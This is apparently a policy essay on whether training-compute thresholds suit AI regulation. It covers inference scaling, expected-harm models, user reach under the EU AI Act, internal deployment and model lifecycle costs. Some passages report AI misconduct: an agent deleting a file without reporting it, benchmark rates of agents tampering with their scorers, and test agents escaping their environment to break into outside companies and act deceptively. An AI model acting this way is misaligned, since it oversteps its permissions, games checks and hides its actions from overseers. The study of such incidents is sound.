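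This is good evidence that total training compute has become a poor guide to ability. It is weaker evidence about inference, because o1 had both additional training and longer reasoning, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The same applies to R1-Zero, an experimental model from DeepSeek. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

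DeepSeek's R1 is the closest real case to Ord's example. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, and notes that it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1, a leading model. But both models reasoned at length before answering, so extra inference cannot be what made up for R1's smaller training compute. More efficient training methods are a likelier explanation, and they would make a compute threshold less reliable even if no model reasoned before answering.

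### Where the gains level off

Ord conceded that many methods of using more inference reach a plateau, after which more computation does not improve performance. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the inference might gain nothing from most of it. Researchers can find methods that keep improving performance with more compute, and Ord took OpenAI's o3 as a sign that they were doing so quickly, since it could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison does not show how much inference alone can improve either one.

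By October 2025 Ord had softened his wording. His February paper had a section on "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, and in its summary he predicted that inference at deployment would "derail" it. In the later version he wrote that inference "complicates" the strategy and could "potentially undermine" it. He kept the 10^24 example but added that governments need not abandon thresholds, because heavily trained models also gain from inference and the most capable models will probably still rely on large amounts of compute.

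The most direct check of the example so far is by Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ruiloba Portilla collected public test results, sorted the models by estimated training compute, and compared the best scores at each inference budget. Models with about 10^24 FLOP of training needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with about 10^25 needed 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. (The two token counts themselves differ by a factor of 14, which is nearer 1.2 orders.)

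Smaller models also use less compute per token. If both groups were compute-optimal, the square-root rule would mean that each token took about three times as much compute on the larger models, so the smaller ones would have needed only four or five times as many operations as the larger ones. Inference may therefore replace training at a better rate in FLOP than the headline figure implies, at least between these two groups.

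Ruiloba Portilla doubts that anyone could continue from there to 10^27. In every period, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training did better at any given token budget. However, the number of tokens at which scores level off has generally grown over time. The data are also limited. Most of the training figures for closed models are estimates, and the tests lean towards science and mathematics. The analysis covers only single runs of a test and leaves out repeated attempts with selection, an important omission because repeated attempts are among the simplest ways to use a very large token budget.

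### Tests at several budgets

Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began publishing results over a range of token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than hacking tests usually allow. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and older models gained less. A run at the full 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

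McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five tests, with ten attempts at each task, and added earlier AISI results on two sets of hacking tasks. Models could submit answers repeatedly, but received feedback on whether each was right in only half the runs. To make the tests comparable, the last column below divides the average gain by the increase in budget, measured on a logarithmic scale.

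| Test | Highest usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
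| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows little gain in the fourth column only because its usual budget was already close to the new limit, and all six models were still improving when the runs ended. On HealthBench, using 600 times as many tokens produced no meaningful improvement. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

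Feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that could keep resubmitting gained 25 points over their first answer when they learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets that sort of feedback from the attempt itself, which either works or fails, but someone designing a pathogen would have to do laboratory work to get it. A single conversion rate between inference and training compute therefore cannot cover both cases.

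AISI has also measured how the token budget affects the length of task a model can complete. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The upward trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

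Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that some of that lengthening occurs simply because long tasks involve more work and so need more tokens. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a 14-hour job fails because it was cut off before it could finish. AISI's data fit this explanation, since the fewest tokens with which any model solved a task rose nearly in proportion to the time a person would take. In such cases, a higher token limit reveals what the model could already do, and a more heavily trained model would have needed many of the same tokens. The limit matters a great deal for testing, but success under a higher one does not mean that inference has made up for missing training. Setting aside the extra tokens that longer tasks need anyway, Redwood guesses that doubling the time horizon might take eight times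 the inference in fields where answers are easy to check.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares letting agents keep working with using the same number of tokens to start afresh many times and keep the best result. The researchers ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents' results improved over the whole range, but by less and less. Restarting gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in budget, because a side with ten times as many independent tries as the other has the best try ten times out of eleven, and odds of ten to one equal 400 points. Beyond a certain budget, the agents gained less than that by continuing, so a user would have done better to start new sessions. The researchers saw curves of the same shape in four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, so the pattern is not confined to the largest models.

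### A hundred agent-years on one problem

The largest known compute budget for a single task went into a mathematical proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize problems still open, by showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, using a model that is not publicly available. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work by one agent running continuously.

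Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages between the agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. That is about 13 million tokens per agent, less than AISI allows in a single hacking run, so the total was large because there were many agents. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

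Even so, the effort probably used little compute compared with a training run. Assuming, for illustration, that the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, 130 billion tokens take about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, which is under 3% of the European threshold and about 0.3% of the American ones. The agents also had to read each other's messages, which would add to this, perhaps by a lot. If a law added the inference compute for one task to the training compute, the total would barely change, even for the most compute-intensive piece of reasoning anyone has reported.

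The proof shows how much a very large budget can achieve when a computer can check the result, as one did here, but it does not show that a weak model could have done the same. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", then its leading public model. Nobody has reported what 10,000 agents running on a 2024 model could do in 88 hours.

### Whether the threshold still catches the right models

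Defenders of training thresholds can accept nearly all of this evidence. If the models that make the best use of inference are above the threshold, the law already covers them, and they only need to be tested with large enough inference budgets. Training compute then works as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler intended. Epoch AI, which criticizes the measure in other ways, also expects new abilities to keep appearing first in the models with the most compute behind them.

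The 2026 results mostly support this reply. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks, and did so more reliably, with the gains on the hacking, mathematics and command-line tests coming mainly from the harder tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones. A large budget thus tends to widen the gap between the best models and the rest, whereas Ord's example works only if a large budget closes that gap.

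But McFadyen and colleagues sorted their models by release date, and a newer model has not necessarily had more training compute. All 12 models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results give little direct information about the small open-weight models that a threshold would miss. Ruiloba Portilla studied two such models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Their estimated training compute, 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, is below the European threshold. The larger model scored higher at every budget. It also gained five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

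The reply is also weaker if the law is meant to guard against a fixed level of ability, such as enough to break into a hospital's network. It then matters whether a model below the threshold can reach that level on a budget a criminal could afford. Ord raises this concern about stolen and open weights, because a person who needs only a few good answers can spend heavily on each, which makes more models good enough.

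Existing studies do not settle this, but an experiment could. Researchers would need models of the same generation with known training compute, some at 10^24 FLOP or a little above and others beyond 10^25 and 10^26. They would give every model the same tools and the same tests of dangerous capabilities, with budgets ranging from thousands of tokens to billions. They would also allow repeated attempts and teams of agents, run every task with and without feedback, and count operations instead of tokens. The experiment would show whether models below the threshold, on their largest budgets, can match the scores of models above it on ordinary budgets. If they level off well short of those scores, training compute remains a sound first filter. If they catch up only on tasks with quick feedback, the filter has a gap for hacking but perhaps not for biology. OpenAI ran part of such an experiment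 in May 2026, when it measured how often its models could solve a famous geometry problem at different budgets, but it tested its own models, and one of them had already found the answer.

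## Scale of use and how risk grows with it

Extra inference on one task changes the quality of one result. Once a model is deployed, the number of results also matters, because a fault that does little damage in one conversation can do a lot of damage across a hundred million conversations.

### Compute, requests and people

Aggregate inference is the compute a model uses for all requests over some period, such as a month. It equals the number of requests multiplied by the average compute per request. Reach is the number of people who interact directly with the model.

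Aggregate inference can be a poor measure of how many people use a model. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, with no outside users. At 1,000 tokens an answer, the same model could answer ten questions for each of 13 million people using roughly the same aggregate inference.

Aggregate inference compute is also an unreliable measure of how much a model is used. If engineers halve the compute per answer, the total halves too, even though people still receive the same number of answers with the same mistakes.

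### How harm adds up

More use can increase harm because small, unrelated mistakes add up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a safety test in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. One such mistake wastes someone's afternoon, but if a company's agents do a hundred million jobs a month, they will make many of them, at a fairly steady rate.

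Harm can also come from a single flaw that acts everywhere at once. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a trick that defeats the safeguards of one copy will probably work on the others, and a bad update reaches all users of a hosted model together. (The developer can also repair a hosted model for everyone at once. It cannot do that for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.)

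Gradual influence is harder to observe. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes chat assistants that present information selectively or frame a subject in a particular way. Each conversation might shift one person's beliefs very slightly. Across millions of users, these shifts could together change what a society believes, even though no single conversation went wrong.

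### A simple model of expected harm

The usual starting point is a multiplication:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure × severity

Suppose agents do 100 million jobs a month, one job in 100,000 destroys something of value, and the average loss is $500. The expected harm is 1,000 failures and $500,000 in losses a month. Doubling the number of jobs would double that harm, and using a model half as likely to fail would then return it to the original level.

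The formula gives an average, which can mislead when failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, the monthly count will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. But they could all come from a shared flaw that appears in one month out of 100 and ruins one job in 1,000 during that month. The average would still be 1,000 failures a month, but 99 months would pass without any, and the other month would have 100,000, costing $50 million.

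Statisticians can express the difference through the correlation between any two jobs, ρ. With N jobs and a chance of failure p, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

With independent failures, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 32. With a shared flaw, ρ is only about 0.001, which a tester comparing pairs of jobs would hardly notice, but the standard deviation is nearly 10,000. The expected harm is the same in both cases if losses simply add up. Often, though, the total harm is greater than the sum of the individual losses, because a company that can compensate 1,000 customers a month may go bankrupt if it must compensate 100,000 at once.

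Severity causes a different problem, because a single average hides the rare disasters. It is better to list the types of failure separately and add them:

expected harm = number of uses × (p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …)

where each p is the chance of one type of failure and each s its severity. Suppose that, besides the $500 losses, one job in ten billion causes $1 billion of damage. At 100 million jobs a month, that adds $10 million to the expected monthly harm, 20 times as much as all the ordinary failures together. Yet such a disaster would happen about once in eight years. A regulator who watched the service for two years would probably never see one, and no feasible test could measure a chance that small.

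According to The Decoder, AISI warns that cheating could become more harmful even if models cheat no more often, since more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

Gradual influence hardly fits the formula, because there is no failure to count and the harm may not grow in proportion to use. For example, if an election is decided by 40,000 votes and a biased model changes the vote of one user in 500, a million users would mean 2,000 changed votes, too few to change the winner. Thirty million users would mean 60,000 changed votes, which could be enough.

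### Differences between models

A law that looked only at volume would assume that models fail at similar rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives reason to doubt that. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or by crossing a boundary they should respect. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. These are the results that Faisal reports:

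| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate, Gemini 3.8 Flash's, is 78 times the lowest, GPT-6.2 Astra's. If both models met such situations equally often, Astra would need 78 times as many jobs as Flash to cheat the same number of times. The individual rates are imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the imprecision is too small to explain a gap of this size.

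These rates come from test scenarios. In everyday use, a request such as translating a letter gives the model little opportunity to cheat, so multiplying 62.8% by the number of requests Gemini 3.8 Flash receives would not reliably show how often it cheats. The ranking may carry over to real work better than the rates do.

A model's failure rate also varies with the type of failure and the instructions it is given. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but a single attempt to get help with biological weapons broke its safeguards only about twice as often (6.2% against 2.9%). In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, though four models cheated more under such warnings. Two companies could therefore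 run the same model at the same volume and have different numbers of failures.

Failures may also cluster around particular people. In one set of figures from Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to make models misbehave. Of those messages, 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 people had any success. Some of the others must have given up after a few messages. But people sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, so far more of them would probably have succeeded if everyone had the same 2.8% chance per message. For deliberate misuse, the number of users may therefore matter less than how many of them are skilled and persistent.

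### How to measure reach

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it inputs and receiving responses, such as by typing questions into a chatbot. They exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an article that a model wrote or receiving an automated decision, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count toward every major model's reach.

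The exclusion makes the number usable but leaves out some of the people a model affects most. If 20 bank employees use a model to screen a million loan applications, its reach is 20 because the applicants are not counted.

People use models through an app or website, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The study proposes a separate count for each route:

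| Route | What the provider counts each month | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App or website with registration | Registered users who send the model more than N requests | Someone has to choose N |
| App or website without registration | Internet addresses that send more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API | Users who make more than N requests | One API user may be an app with a million users of its own |

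N should be above one, so that a single try does not count, but low enough to include casual users. Röttger and colleagues reject two easier methods. Public signs of popularity, such as downloads and search traffic, are too indirect a measure of actual use. Surveys fail because the Act regulates specific models, and most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

Under their proposal, whoever makes a model available to users would send the authorities a monthly file with these counts for each model. This includes companies offering someone else's model, so an app built on an API would report its own users, which would correct most of the undercount. The authorities would add up the figures for each model. Only providers above a reporting threshold, probably some thousands of users, would have to report, and the researchers expect this to cover hundreds of companies. Reach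 would count towards a model's systemic risk only above a much higher threshold, probably millions of users. Since nobody knows the true distribution of users, the researchers suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

Requiring providers to report user numbers above a threshold looks practical, mainly because most already track their users. But five thousand small apps with 900 users each would together have 4.5 million users and might report none of them. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large providers to account for most use, which would keep that gap small. A company could also spread its users over several versions of a model so that no version reached the threshold. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the authorities to demand such reports.

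They think "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so its harms are probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities. But they also think these harms are almost certainly happening already, because people use the models so widely and ordinary, well-meant use is enough to cause them. Any reasonably capable model could reinforce stereotypes or mislead people about climate change.

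Some harm of this kind is plausibly occurring, but the study does not measure how much any model has changed what people believe. Its reassurance about catastrophes is also narrower than it sounds, because it leaves out models in hospitals, financial systems and infrastructure, where one shared flaw could do the most damage.

Putting a widely used model under the Act would not by itself address these harms. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for such models, the latest available when the researchers wrote, singled out four systemic risks, all from frontier capabilities. Protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce political bias. Röttger and colleagues think the more general duties, such as reporting on risks and how the developer reduces them, could include tests for bias.

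### Annex XIII

The AI Act already gives reach a place in the law. When the Commission decides whether a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) the training compute, or related measures such as the cost, time or energy of training
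- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- (e) results on tests of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- (f) whether it has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it
- (g) the number of registered end-users

Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption about one criterion, which the Commission weighs with the rest, so passing that number does not automatically bring a model under the systemic-risk rules. The figure is based on availability, so a business user who registers but never sends a request might count, whereas the Joint Research Centre study would count only active users. The annex gives no figure for end-users.

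The Act is less clear about whether reach alone could be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. On a strict reading, a widely used model without those capabilities could never qualify.

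### Harm without any users

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the evaluation, and MLex (2026) reports that the models were unreleased. Because no member of the public was using the models, they had no reach and no business users or registered end-users to count under Annex XIII.

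Other cases followed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed attacks by its Claude model on three organisations during testing. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described agents that took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, so the problem also occurs outside developers' own tests.

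A measure of aggregate inference that included internal use would have counted the July evaluation's computation, but would not have distinguished it from any other computation. The number of uses in the expected-harm formula was tiny compared with that of a public service. The harm came from what the agents could do and which systems they reached.

Developers also use unreleased models for ordinary work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available for use within the company that developed it, whether for a few months before release or permanently. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. METR, which Pistillo cites, found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Developers use some of these internal models to help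 build their successors.

The definition of deployment must therefore cover use before the first customer, including use by the developer's own staff and by agents that the developer runs unsupervised. It must also cover tests, run by the developer or an outside evaluator, in which a capable agent can run commands. This includes tests with no planned connection to the outside world, because the agents in July were not meant to leave the test environment.

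A developer must run a model to find out whether it is safe, so a rule that requires tests before deployment becomes circular if running the model counts as deployment. The law can avoid this by attaching different duties to different stages. Developers could be required to contain a capable agent securely and report incidents from its first test, assess its risks before staff begin to rely on it, and meet the full set of duties before release. California's SB 53 already does part of this by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

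### The dispute over the research exemption

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

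Pistillo makes the best argument that the Act covers internal models. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Internal models need tools and permissions to be useful, so they are nearly always part of such a system. Their developers would then have the same duties as for a released model.

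But the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The meaning of "in the Union" is also uncertain for a model that runs in California. Pistillo concludes that testing before internal deployment arguably remains outside the Act, so even a reading that covers everyday staff use might not cover the July evaluation.

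One way around that is to argue that an agent attacking a real company is no longer in a test, or is at least in a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The other is to rely on Article 55 and the code of practice, which require developers of models with systemic risk to manage that risk throughout the model's life, including before release. This argument works best if the model later goes on sale.

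The Commission has not committed to either. It told MLex in September that internal use like OpenAI's and Anthropic's might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers such cases.

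Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. People familiar with the matter think the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would force it to take a position on how far the exemption goes.

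## The lifetime cost of an AI model

An AI model costs money before its release, while people use it, and sometimes after its developer has replaced it. The Pentagon's four categories of lifecycle cost cover all of these stages:

| Pentagon category | Equivalent for an AI model | Who usually pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Experiments, data, failed and final training runs, research staff | The developer |
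| Procurement | Data-centre capacity | Cloud companies, which charge the developer rent |
| Operating and support | Inference, updates, customer support, monitoring | The developer, or whoever runs an open-weight model |
| Disposal | Withdrawing the model, moving its users to another, storing or deleting the weights | The developer and its customers |

Procurement is the worst fit. A navy pays for every ship, but a developer can copy a model's weights for almost nothing and has to buy only the capacity to run the copies. Chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. However, Anthropic has begun to lease equipment directly, and has $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip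 maker Broadcom, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026).

Researchers proposed lifecycle accounting for AI before chatbots were common. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, separate the one-off cost of creating a system, C, from the cost of applying it to each new user or task:

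total cost = C + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

As n grows, more users share the one-off cost, and the average cost per application approaches the average of C₁ to Cₙ. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has reason to spend more on C if this lowers the cost of each later use. Language-model developers do this when they train a small model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also count costs that fall on outsiders. Companies that replaced call-centre staff with automated phone menus saved on wages, but their customers lost time and got frustrated.

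### What developers spend on research, training and serving

Developers rarely publish a breakdown of their spending. The table below compares the cost of research and development (R&D) with the cost of running models for users. TechSpot reported the OpenAI figures, and Epoch AI compiled the others. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

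| Developer and period | R&D | Running models | Running models, as share of both | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7.81 billion | $2.65 billion | 25% | Leaked accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $19.18 billion | $7.5 billion | 28% | Leaked accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (compute only) | $2.7 billion | 40% | Estimate from press reports |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million (compute only) | $38 million | 21% | Company filing |
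| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million (compute only) | $9 million | 5% | Company filing |

OpenAI's 2025 accounts are audited, but the company has not filed them with a regulator. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that the writer Ed Zitron made them public and the Financial Times verified them. The R&D figure covers more than compute. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of it to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, and much of the rest presumably went to staff.

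The split is more even for compute alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Accounting choices explain part of the difference. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) calculate that 40% to 50% of OpenAI's 2025 inference spending went to serving free users, and they suspect that the company recorded some of that spending as sales and marketing.

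Anthropic's own filing gives a rough check on the press reports. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, uses the filing to put compute and infrastructure costs at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Tully's ratio of revenue to compute cost for the last quarter implies about $3 billion more. The year's total would then be about $7.4 billion, a little above the $6.8 billion in the table. No public source confirms how Anthropic split this spending.

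Final training runs, which produce the weights that people use, account for only a small part of R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their total R&D compute spending, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed in use and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For OpenAI, both the total and the cost of the final runs are estimates.

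These are shares of spending. The final run's share of operations is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Still, a law that counts only the operations that produced a model's weights misses most of what the developer spent on research.

The most detailed public accounts of 2026 do not separate training costs from serving costs. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for selling shares to the public, on 26 October. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing added $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Sacra points out that this expense covers more than answering customers' requests. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing also omits how many tokens Anthropic's models processed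 and what each token cost. They want American regulators to require such figures, just as regulators already require oil companies to report their production and average cost per barrel.

### Costs that several models share

The cost of a single model would remain uncertain even with full access to its developer's books. Sevilla and colleagues tried to estimate it for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Because the available figures cover the whole company, they had to estimate the combined cost of everything OpenAI offered in those four months. They put inference at about $4 billion, staff at $1 billion, marketing at $0.5 billion and administration at $0.2 billion, against revenue of $6 billion.

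R&D was harder. Work on the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3 also helped to produce GPT-5, and GPT-5 will have helped its successors. Some experiments failed and changed nothing. Sevilla and colleagues found no clean way to assign these costs, so for illustration they counted the four months of R&D before GPT-5's release. Other rules give very different answers:

| R&D assigned to GPT-5 | R&D cost | Inference as share of R&D plus inference |
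| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training run only, at a tenth of four months' R&D | $0.5 billion | 89% |
| Four months of R&D before release | $5 billion | 44% |
| All of OpenAI's R&D in 2025 | $15 billion | 21% |

The first row applies the 2024 ratio for final training runs and is a rough guess. The other two use Sevilla and colleagues' estimates, which are probably low, since R&D spending for 2025 was $19.18 billion according to the leaked accounts. But the choice of rule matters far more than any error in the estimates, because depending on the rule, nearly all of GPT-5's costs can appear to come either before or after release.

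One training run can also produce several products. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards and customers. An accountant could assign the training cost to either product, or split it between them by revenue, tokens or users.

A model's development costs can even include spending by another company. Anthropic has disclosed, as Denain and Wu recount, that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Part of the cost of making MiniMax's models therefore appears in Anthropic's accounts.

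Data-centre capacity is the largest shared cost. Anthropic typically contracts for it 12 to 18 months ahead, often before the models that will use it exist. Sacra puts Anthropic's total purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, with about half due between 2031 and 2045. The same chips can train one model this month and serve another the next. The type of contract can also affect when the cost is reported. Anthropic records the expense of a cloud service as the capacity becomes available, but spreads the cost of leased equipment over time.

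### Fifty days of use

Operations are easier to assign to a single model than dollars. Consider a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. (These are its active parameters. Many large models use only some of their weights at a time.) Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual approximation of two operations per active parameter for each token of inference, so each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Inference matches the training run after

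10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^14 tokens

At 10 trillion tokens a day, that takes 50 days.

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, whatever the size of the model. Total inference compute therefore equals training compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. This happens sooner with very long inputs, because relating each token to the text before it takes extra operations.

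Nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens a leading model processes, but Anthropic's revenue suggests that 10 trillion a day is the right order of magnitude for a large developer. The company took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so that revenue would pay for about 9 trillion output tokens or 46 trillion input tokens a day. This is only a rough check, because actual sales also include other models, discounts and subscriptions. A single model would process fewer tokens than the developer's total.

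The 50 days depend almost entirely on how many people use the model. Here is the same model at three levels of use:

| Tokens a day | Time for inference to match training | Training plus one year of inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 trillion | 50 days | 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100 billion | Almost 14 years | 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 billion | About 1,400 years | 1.0007 × 10^26 FLOP |

The weights are identical in every row, so the model can do the same things, including dangerous ones, but its lifetime compute after a year differs by a factor of eight.

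Lifetime compute can even rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose a simple chatbot has 10 billion active parameters and took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the European threshold. If it processes 10 trillion tokens a day, its lifetime compute passes 10^26 FLOP in about 16 months. A much stronger model with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, might process only a billion tokens a day for a small group of researchers. It would take 137 years to reach the same total.

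A model's popularity is some evidence of its capability, because customers move their work to whichever model does it best. But they also choose by price and convenience. Google can build Gemini into its search engine and Android, which brings in users whether or not Gemini is the strongest model available.

### The argument from defence

The case for bringing lifecycle cost into AI rules borrows its reasoning from weapons buying:

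1. Most of a system's cost falls after purchase.
2. Decisions made early fix most of that later cost.
3. So whoever approves the system should weigh the cost of its whole life.

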